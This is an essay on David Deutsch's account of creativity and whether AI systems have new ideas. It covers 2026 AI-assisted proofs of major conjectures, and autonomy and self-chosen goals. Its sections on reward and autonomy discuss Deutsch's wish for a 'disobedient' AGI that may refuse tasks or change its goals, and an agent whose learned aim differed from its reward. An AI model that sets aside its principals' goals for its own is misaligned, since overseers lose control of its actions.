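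This overlooks that a checker can recognize an answer without containing it. A program that checks mathematical proofs will accept a valid proof that no one has imagined, so machine-found proofs are an important test of Deutsch's view. His argument is stronger for dark matter. The forum critic suggested that an explanation need only fit the existing data, but the myth of Persephone fitted all the data the Greeks had. A checker would have to reject bad explanations that fit, and nobody knows how to program a general test of whether an explanation is hard to vary. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) compares this criterion with more formal principles in deep learning. If someone turned it into a score, engineers could train for it. Deutsch would still object that people also criticize and change their standards, so no fixed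 score would be enough.

### Does a fixed criterion limit what a machine can think?

Deutsch's main example of a fixed criterion is chess. He says that every improvement in chess programs since 1948 came from confining their search more narrowly to moves likely to win. A thinker has to be able to consider ideas outside the expected ones. In the dialogue with Pinker, he imagined someone in 1900 building a machine to find new ways to generate electricity. Nobody would have expected the answer to involve uranium, and a machine unable to consider uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

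The uranium example counts against a machine whose designers have restricted its subject matter, but less strongly against a language model, which can write about any subject, including uranium. Developers fix how they score the model during training, but that doesn't by itself determine which ideas the finished model can express. Deutsch argues separately that a thinker must choose its own goals, but the uranium example doesn't establish this.

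Deutsch's account of human origins makes the difficulty worse. He argues that the human brain evolved because people needed to copy their elders' complicated skills, not because innovation was useful, since for hundreds of thousands of years there was almost no innovation. To copy someone making a fire, a person must guess what each action is for. So on his account, pressure to imitate produced creative minds. Pretraining also rewards imitation, and an optimist could argue that predicting what people write sometimes requires working out what they mean.

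Deutsch distinguishes human imitation from aping, which means copying actions without understanding them, and says that aping works only for behaviour of very limited complexity. Language models imitate extremely complex behaviour, such as writing software. So either they have some understanding, or a machine with enough examples can ape far more than an animal can. Deutsch would have to choose the second explanation, which is reasonable because language models are trained on trillions of words, far more examples than any ape has had.

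### What a trained network contains

Researchers can look inside a network for evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. In a well-known example, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw only some of the possible sums during training. At first it memorized those and failed on the rest, but after much more training it got nearly all the sums right. The researchers found that it had learned, without being given the method, to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and add the angles.

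So fitting data can produce a general method that isn't in the data. Deutsch could accept this and still deny that the network had explained anything. He grants that genes contain knowledge that works in new situations, although they contain no explanation of why it works. He used this point in *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. He thought this looked like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that a sophisticated inherited program could produce the jump, just as a wolf's genes let it chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen. He added that a cat can't tell a story afterwards about what it did.

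Language models can tell stories and write out reasons for what they do. This doesn't prove that they create explanations, since people have supplied them with millions of examples of both. But it means these abilities, which were the easiest test, can no longer distinguish a creative system from a sophisticated inherited program, and Deutsch has not offered a precise replacement.

### Is human creativity also recombination?

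Supporters of Deutsch often say that language models only rearrange what people have written. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this remixing with human invention. But Deutsch can't distinguish the two by rearrangement alone, because he writes that human minds create theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas", with the intention of improving them. If there is a difference, it must be in the intention and the criticism.

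In 2023, Deutsch told Pinker that he didn't consider ChatGPT creative. Pinker answered that its poem about electrons, on Deutsch's own website, seemed pretty creative. Deutsch pointed out that a calculator can also produce a number nobody has seen before. The comparison shows that novelty isn't enough for creativity. But a poem also has to make sense, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's poem was only as creative as a new number.

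Later in the conversation, Pinker suggested that human creativity might consist of open-ended processes that combine ideas, in which tiny initial differences between two people grow into large ones. Deutsch said this captured much of what he meant, but insisted that we should explain the result by people's ideas and decisions, not their molecules. He also described himself as a computer program, so he can't object to language models for being mechanical.

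### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. His hardware argument is that brains are universal computers, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run, and technology can extend both. He also addresses the suspicion that aliens or AGIs might grasp concepts that no human ever could. He answers that one could say this about any subject, so it is a bad explanation unless someone can give a reason why a particular concept is beyond us.

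The step from computing to understanding is doubtful. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a kindergarten child who learns every basic logical operation. The child could carry out any computation by hand but would have no idea what it was for. A commenter there added that we couldn't think of an example of a concept beyond human thought even if one existed, so our failure to find one is weak evidence that there are none. Deutsch's demand for a reason is a sensible rule for debate, but it doesn't show that no such concept exists.

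In an essay published two weeks before the interview, Patel argued that the theory can't account for clever animals and unintelligent humans. In the interview, he objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He doubted that they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, differences between people lie in what they have learned and want to learn. He compared this to the case of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

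Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that such twins share, and that this treatment might affect their scores. That is possible, but he named no such trait and gave no evidence that one has so large an effect. Patel's explanation, that brains differ in ways that affect learning, is simpler.

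Patel could be right about IQ without refuting universality. A slow computer with little memory is still universal, and a person who learns slowly could still be a universal explainer. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes the related complaint that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Deutsch answers that technology could augment the slower mind. His argument about AI depends on whether a machine could have part of the ability to explain.

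He thinks not, because universality in computing is all or nothing. But people can make progress toward a universal machine before they have one. In the 1820s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began building the Difference Engine, which could only calculate tables. While working on it he designed the Analytical Engine, a universal computer that, like the Difference Engine, stored and added digits with toothed wheels. The Difference Engine was clearly progress toward a universal computer, even though it wasn't universal to any degree.

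### Pinker's many gadgets

Pinker rejects the idea that there is a single ability to find. He thinks of intelligence as a gadget, an algorithm or set of algorithms for solving some problems in some environments, and he calls AGI an incoherent concept. Someone who imagines intelligence as a powerful substance will expect a machine with more of it to do anything. Pinker expects specialized systems to work better, and he doubted that it made sense to hope ChatGPT would one day drive a car.

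Deutsch objected to the word "algorithm" because in mathematics an algorithm must finish and produce the result it was designed to compute, whereas someone trying to solve a physics problem may instead show, a year later, that it is insoluble. Pinker accepted the correction, since he only meant some kind of mechanism. Deutsch's more substantial reply was that washing machines once had custom-built circuits, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers now program those instead. Pinker answered that nobody would use a washing machine's chip to play video games, and Deutsch agreed that specialized hardware would remain useful for some purposes.

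Language models have since provided support for Deutsch's view that generality is valuable, because one model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. They don't show that he is right that only a single idea is missing. If Pinker is right that thinking consists of many mechanisms, a machine with only some of them would be a partial thinker.

### What Deutsch has said since ChatGPT

Deutsch told Pinker that he wouldn't want to lose ChatGPT and that better AI would be useful in every walk of life, but he saw no sign of AGI. His position was much the same in September 2025. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations, not of turning "prompts into output". He also repeated his view that science does not extract theories from data.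 But he accepted a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, involving a future model that solves quantum gravity.

In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, another interview from that month, he says that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanatory knowledge, because their technology had too many interdependent parts for genes alone to have produced it. Nobody can ask a Neanderthal about motivations, so he infers the ability from what they made. This raises the question of whether his standard of evidence would allow the same inference about a language model. He could reject that inference because the model learned from human writing, which could be the source of whatever it produces. That reply becomes weaker the further a machine's work goes beyond anything people have written.

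## Whether machines now produce new ideas: the evidence from mathematics

During 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first of these results to May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known question about distances between points. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. Nobody had published proofs of these theorems, so the models can't simply have copied them. That makes mathematics the best place to look for evidence that a language model can have a new idea.

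### Three kinds of new idea

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She also described three ways of coming up with a new idea.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey connected Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n above 2, to elliptic curves, which number theorists already studied for other reasons. He noticed that any solution to the equation would produce an elliptic curve with strange properties. Kenneth Ribet then showed that such a curve would contradict a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture in 1994 to establish Fermat's last theorem.

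Exploratory creativity means finding something new within a fixed set of rules. For example, in the 1970s Marjorie Rice, an amateur mathematician from California, kept the existing definition of a tiling and found four new types of pentagon that cover a floor without gaps.

Transformational creativity changes the rules. Boden's example is the geometry that appeared when mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. In this geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

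The last two kinds are harder to tell apart than they look. To be useful, Boden's "space" has to mean the concepts and methods that mathematicians had at the time. Nearly all of modern mathematics, including non-Euclidean geometry, follows from a short list of axioms about sets. If the space included everything that follows from them, no mathematician of the past century would have done more than explore it.

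### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a function called zeta equals zero. It matters because those zeros control how prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

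A person, Levent Alpöge, chose this problem. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that his dream was to solve it. He later joined Anthropic and worked on it with the company's model, Claude, from 6 October to 16 November 2026. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that, by Alpöge's account, he set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work.

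The starting point was also human. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of certain equations. He built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so this limits the number of solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros were repeated, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

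Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A simple case shows why this is useful: a whole number divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 can only be zero.

Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. He admits that he is not an expert in the mathematics they use, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". So the plan was largely his, but Claude did more than fill in details he could have supplied himself.

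It is harder to say how new the ideas are. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. The proof connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised mathematicians. The connection isn't entirely new, since Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, but nobody had used it to get this result. In Boden's terms, the proof is at least combinational. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is deep new theory and how much uses existing techniques (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*).

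NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist in the problem, doubts that any human was close to this proof and expects people to find simpler ones. But months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately circulated a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is right, the theorem was within human reach, though Claude's contribution would be no less original.

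### Four more proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*.

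The dispute here is about the approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on the same kind of problem, and they posted their own papers on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it, Live Science reported that month. The agents carried out the plan extremely fast, but whether they also found it or took it from people depends on who is right. The answer was new either way, but until somebody settles the dispute, this proof is weak evidence about where the idea came from. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that blow-up can happen without an outside force.

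The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new idea. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002, and an OpenAI model proved it in October 2026. It concerns how well a computer can approximate the answer to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is to split a network into two group so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, so few people were better placed to tell whether the idea was new.

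Local smoothing, a conjecture from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day. The result also settles the restriction and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. But people had already worked out over decades that local smoothing implies the other two conjectures, so the models supplied one very difficult step in an argument that humans had built.

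VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each combines about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a computer only a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

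Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Several of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. That would be more impressive than any single proof, because a tool that works on many problems is close to what mathematicians mean by a theory. But the framework may be less new than it sounds. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed a geometric attack on problems of this kind in 2001, and two companies reaching the same theorem on the same day suggests that much of what they needed was already in the literature. The same could be said of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus in the late 1600s and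 are still considered creative.

### "Only recombination"

There is an argument that the models' 2026 proofs refute the common claim that language models can only recombine what humans have written. If that claim were true, every important idea in the proofs would already be somewhere in the literature. But at least one proof contains a central construction that an expert did not recognize from anywhere.

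A critic can reply that the new construction is made of older pieces. No doubt it is, but in that sense people only recombine too, as Deutsch's own account of creativity implies. If "recombination" instead means stitching together published arguments, the Unique Games proof seems to be a counterexample to the claim that machines only recombine.

The claim describes some of the results fairly well. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the proof combined many things that "people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together, which is combinational creativity. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the 1939 Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample, which is exploration in Boden's sense. None of the results is yet a clear case of transformation. The test would be whether mathematicians start to use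 a machine's concepts on their own problems, as they did with the concepts of non-Euclidean geometry, and this usually takes years.

### Inherited problems and a mechanical referee

People had posed all five problems, the most recent 24 years ago. Posing good problems is a large part of mathematics, and Riemann is famous for a conjecture he never proved. Some papers now record this division of labour. One 2026 paper on the zeta function lists Claude as its author and credits Claude with the argument and Jarred Sumner, an engineer, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

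But human mathematicians also spend most of their time on problems that other people posed. Wiles read about Fermat's last theorem as a boy, more than three centuries after Fermat wrote it down, and nobody thinks this made his proof less creative. It is possible to have new ideas about somebody else's problem. The machine proofs don't show whether a machine would ever have thought the problem worth posing, which is a different ability.

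Automatic checking also matters. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, a small program called the kernel compares each step of a proof with basic logical axioms and rejects the proof if there is a gap. This makes it worthwhile to attempt a proof an enormous number of times. If each attempt at a theorem has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Lean can identify a successful attempt automatically, so nobody has to read 10,000 convincing manuscripts, nearly all of them wrong, to find it.

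So success in mathematics doesn't imply equal success in history or philosophy, where nothing can check an argument the way Lean checks a proof. But the ideas come from whatever proposes the proofs, since Lean can reject a bad proof but can't suggest a better one. There are far too many possible proofs to find a good one by blind search, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of success requires very good guesses.

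### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The more serious worry is that a proof can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why. For example, the sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra proves this, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so adding the next odd number always gives the next square. But many people feel they understand why only when they see a picture. If you arrange dots in a square, the next odd number is the number of dots in the L-shaped border that makes the square one row and one column bigger.

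Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no written account that a mathematician could follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". He and others argue that mathematicians usually want a proof to provide concepts that make the result understandable. A calculator can't subtract three from two until someone has invented the concept of negative numbers.

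Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had made a similar point in September, in a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. It used to be a good proxy, because a person could hardly have proved the Riemann hypothesis without learning a lot about why it is true, and would then have explained it to everyone else. Once a machine can produce a correct proof that nobody has read, solving a problem no longer shows that anyone understands it.

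This is a good argument about what mathematicians should want. As an argument that machines have no new ideas, it is weaker, because a proof can contain a brilliant idea and bury it. Much of the Riemann proof's length had little to do with its central argument. Only 6.6% of it was the final argument, and the rest built the tools, including mature theories that nobody had yet written in Lean, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. (Alpöge had also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called this a joke, as *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.)

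Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all of it while people gave directions and advice. Sernau says some parts needed completely different arguments. Two long expositions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, followed within days, also written with a lot of help from AI. Rubinstein's own draft had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete.

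Buzzard's description was already becoming out of date by the end of November, because the models had begun to help explain what they had proved. Deutsch could still say that people are doing the explaining and using the models as assistants. The best evidence against him would be a short, illuminating proof that a model wrote without anyone telling it what to look for. The shortened Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard, because people asked for it and steered the work.

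### Superintelligence and the invention gap

Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired in 2025 to lead its superintelligence laboratory, took the Riemann proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects claims of this kind. Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the actual proof took six weeks and relied on a mathematician who knew where to start.

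Wang is right that something extraordinary happened. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this one. But success in one field doesn't meet Bostrom's definition. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

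The best systems now score close to 100% on ARC Prize's puzzles, but the foundation sees a different limit to current AI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports its view that leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. The foundation thinks the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs used the same abilities that its latest puzzles require: working out a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. It thinks the models still do not create new ideas, as opposed to applying known ones, and calls this the invention gap.

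The foundation plans to launch a test of it, ARC-AGI-4, in the first three months of 2027. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation. Such a test will be difficult to design. A program can mark a puzzle because the designer knows the answer, but a test that checks for an invention the designer already knows can't reward a different and better one. The test could instead score what an invention makes possible. For example, a system might have to devise its own tool or notation in an unfamiliar world, and the test could then measure how much easier later tasks become.

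If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, it is evidence against an invention gap. ARC Prize could reply that one new construction, on a problem people had already stated precisely, doesn't show that a model can invent reliably or without being given such a problem. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the gap about how often and how independently machines invent, rather than whether they can.

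### A comparable test outside mathematics

A scientific equivalent of these proofs would start with an unanswered question. The machine would have to propose an explanation that an experiment could disprove, not just a prediction. Someone would also need to record what people contributed, because the Navier–Stokes dispute lacks such a record.

*Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) describes TasteVal, which tests part of this for AI research itself. Models get eight research problems, such as improving the data for training a language model, and have to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did significantly better than a group of 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Its advantage was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. TasteVal's definition of research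 taste includes choosing interesting problems, but the test doesn't measure that part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral observer, wrote at the start of 2026 that AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. By October, the mathematical results and tests like this one had made him more confident that AI would soon be able to improve itself.

One case in biology involved a real discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people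 had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

Even if the agents found the system entirely by themselves, they did so by exploring a database, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes were for. A model would come much closer to what Deutsch means by creating an explanation if it proposed a function for the enzymes and a reason the bacteria would need it, and laboratory experiments showed the proposal was right.

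## Choosing one's own problems and goals

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. The Decoder quotes Deutsch's view that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, so for him a machine that only solves other people's problems lacks the main part of human thinking. Engineers call many of these systems autonomous, but the word has at least three meanings, and Deutsch's argument concerns only one of them.

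### Three meanings of autonomy

In the weakest sense, a machine is autonomous if it works without supervision. In a stronger sense, it works out how to reach a goal someone has given it and changes its plan when something goes wrong. In the strongest sense, it chooses the goal and can later replace it with another. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that AI researchers and roboticists usually call a machine autonomous if it needs no human guidance, whereas philosophers follow Kant, who understood autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law". A self-driving car chooses its lane and speed in ordinary traffic, but it does not decide where to go.

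| | Works unsupervised | Finds its own way to a given goal | Chooses or changes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Only by choosing moves | No |
| Coding agent in 2026 | Yes, often for hours | Yes | Only goals within the task |
| Child who abandons chess to invent a game | Not necessarily | Perhaps badly | Yes |

A coding agent told to make a website load faster may rewrite the database queries, discover that this breaks the login page, and try something else. It makes real decisions, but they all serve the request, and it won't conclude that the website isn't worth having. The child may lose every game and have a parent watching the whole time. METR's time horizon measures progress in the first two columns, so it could keep doubling for years without providing evidence about the third.

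A thinker can be independent without changing its goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) challenges the idea that an agent with an unchanging goal can't be fully autonomous. A doctor who decides at twenty to treat the sick and never wavers is no less independent than one who tries four careers, as long as the first doctor could reconsider.

Many writers on AI risk, including Bostrom, have argued that a rational machine would never change its own final goal. For example, a machine whose final goal is to win as many chess games as possible would win fewer if it rewrote itself to prefer draughts, so by its present goal the change would be a mistake. Totschnig thinks this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about goals, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal as it developed. Dennis also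 rejects the argument, and doubts that an AI would act purely to maximize a single quantity. Language models are less like such maximizers than the chess machine is, since no engineer writes a final goal into them.

### Deutsch's case against training by reward

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", Deutsch compares a chess engine with an AGI that has learned to play chess. The AGI could try to win, decide halfway through to play for the most interesting position instead, or refuse to play at all. The engine only searches for winning moves, so it can't consider the other options.

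Ordinary programs have a specification, so someone can check whether the output is right for a given input. A program that sorts names succeeds if the names come out in alphabetical order. Deutsch argues that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality" because its objectives are ideas that it creates, criticizes and replaces, just as it does with explanations. For example, a researcher looking for a cure for a disease may come to think that preventing it is a better aim. A test that only rewarded cures would count this change of mind as a failure.

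Training sets a test first and then strengthens whatever passes it. Deutsch concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI must stop "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". He thinks constant external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to a thinking program, as they are to creative people.

Deutsch's evidence for this comes from prehistory. He blames the near-absence of innovation among early humans on cultures that trained children to dread anything new, so that by adulthood they had "in effect been reduced to AIs". This is speculative, and small, scattered populations might explain much of the slow progress, though Deutsch doubts that population was ever the biggest factor. But if creative people can spend their whole lives doing only what earns approval, an observer can't easily tell a thinker suppressed by training from a machine that could never think.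 Deutsch says that present-day AI is not a disabled AGI, but his history doesn't show how he could check this.

### An exam in disobedience

Introductory courses sometimes describe a computer as a Totally Obedient Moron. Deutsch wants the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He compares testing a program for disobedience to making disobedience a compulsory school subject, with an exam at the end of term and extra credit for not turning up. A pupil who stays away to get the credit is still doing what the school wants. Similarly, if trainers reward a model for refusing instructions, it learns to refuse when refusing is rewarded.

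This is a good argument against making disobedience a training target, but people can still notice and learn from disobedience that nobody rewarded, as a teacher might when a pupil skips a lesson to build a raft. Deutsch partly accepts this, since he expects us to recognize an AGI when we see one, but he doesn't think that recognizing one will help anyone write the program.

Observers would also have to rule out mistakes. A navigation system that takes a driver to the wrong Newport has failed to follow its instructions without choosing a destination of its own. To choose, a system would have to understand what someone asked for and prefer something else, for a reason it could reconsider.

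### Goals that came from outside

One objection to Deutsch's argument is that people didn't choose their basic drives either. Natural selection gave us hunger, curiosity and a liking for company, and its criterion, leaving descendants, was as fixed as any trainer's. Yet people take vows of celibacy and spend decades on theorems, so a fixed criterion can produce a creature that chooses its own goals. The argument doesn't sufficiently separate the test that shapes a system from the aims the system ends up with.

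Deutsch can hardly deny that this happened, because he believes that evolution produced the only thinkers we know of. His main objection to evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world is moral, because a successful experiment would have caused vast suffering along the way. He could reply that survival is a much looser criterion than an exam mark, since a species can survive in countless ways while a mathematics problem may have only one right answer. But that is a difference of degree, and trainers can make their criteria looser too.

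David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues proposed the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis in 2021 (described in Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, *Habitats*, 2026). It holds that maximizing reward may be an adequate basis for general intelligence, which is almost exactly what Deutsch denies.

There is also experimental evidence that a system's aim can differ from its reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. This helps the objection only partly, because the agent didn't choose the aim of running right and had no way to ask whether it was worthwhile. A fixed reward can easily produce unexpected aims, but nobody has yet shown how to produce aims that the system can criticize.

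### Asking a machine to pick its own task

Telling a language model to choose its own goals may not be enough to make it choose original ones. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a model that could write and run code, read and write files, and keep notes between sessions. The researchers told it to be curious and set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for detecting square numbers. It solved these tasks well, but they are standard exercises in programming tutorials. It also repeated tasks it hadn't recorded, and it didn't explore its files unless the instructions encouraged it to.

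The model had only 4 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Nachkov and colleagues think the main problem is that nobody had trained it to generate tasks, and they expect training to help. Deutsch would say that such training defeats the purpose. But people also learn how to find good questions from parents, schools and supervisors, and they can still ask original ones.

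*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared larger models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a hidden recipe, and the player chose which potion to attempt on each of 144 turns. Nobody told the players that a test on all the recipes would follow, or paid them for learning. People spread their attempts widely. The entropy of their choices, a measure of variety, averaged 1.67, and choosing all six equally often would give 1.79. People got 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% in the test.

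GPT-5 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because it tended to find an easy recipe and brew it repeatedly. Qwen3 did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead moved between potions in cycles, as many people did, and had nearly perfect scores on the recipes it had been free to practise. Language models therefore don't inevitably repeat easy successes. The main models compared all date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking it to reason first reduced the drop in its test score but hardly changed which potions it chose.

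Choosing among six given potions is still far from thinking of a seventh. Separate runs of the same model also varied much less than separate people did, which could matter in science, where a field benefits from researchers who disagree about what is worth studying.

### Building curiosity

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make machines that look for things to learn. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had an early idea of rewarding a program for surprise, measured by the error in its predictions. But random static on a television is always surprising, so the program may never stop watching it. Later versions reward learning progress, which is how quickly the error falls. Suppose a program's error stays at 90% for the static and 5% for a familiar maze, but falls from 60% to 40% for a new puzzle. Rewarding progress favours the puzzle, even though the static is more surprising.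 Agents that set their own goals in ways like this are called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that today's language-model agents mostly lack curiosity. They say a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions as it goes, retain the improvements, and choose actions for what it expects to learn from them. For example, an agent investigating a new material should run the experiment that best separates its competing hypotheses, rather than work through a varied list of experiments in any order. For its curiosity to be open-ended, the agent must also decide what to investigate.

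Amayuelas and colleagues find systems that meet the first four conditions but none that meets all five. Even systems that developers describe as open-ended usually start from someone else's problem. In *CORAL* (2026), several agents work on "open-ended discovery", but each task comes with a description and a program that scores the answers. AutoDiscovery, which Amayuelas and colleagues think comes closest, looks for hypotheses whose tests would most change its beliefs. Nobody gives it a research question, but people supply the data. That seems a fairly mild restriction, since many scientists build their careers on data that others collected. A stronger objection is that its designers decided that a question is worth asking if the answer would change the system's beliefs.

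### Searching without an objective

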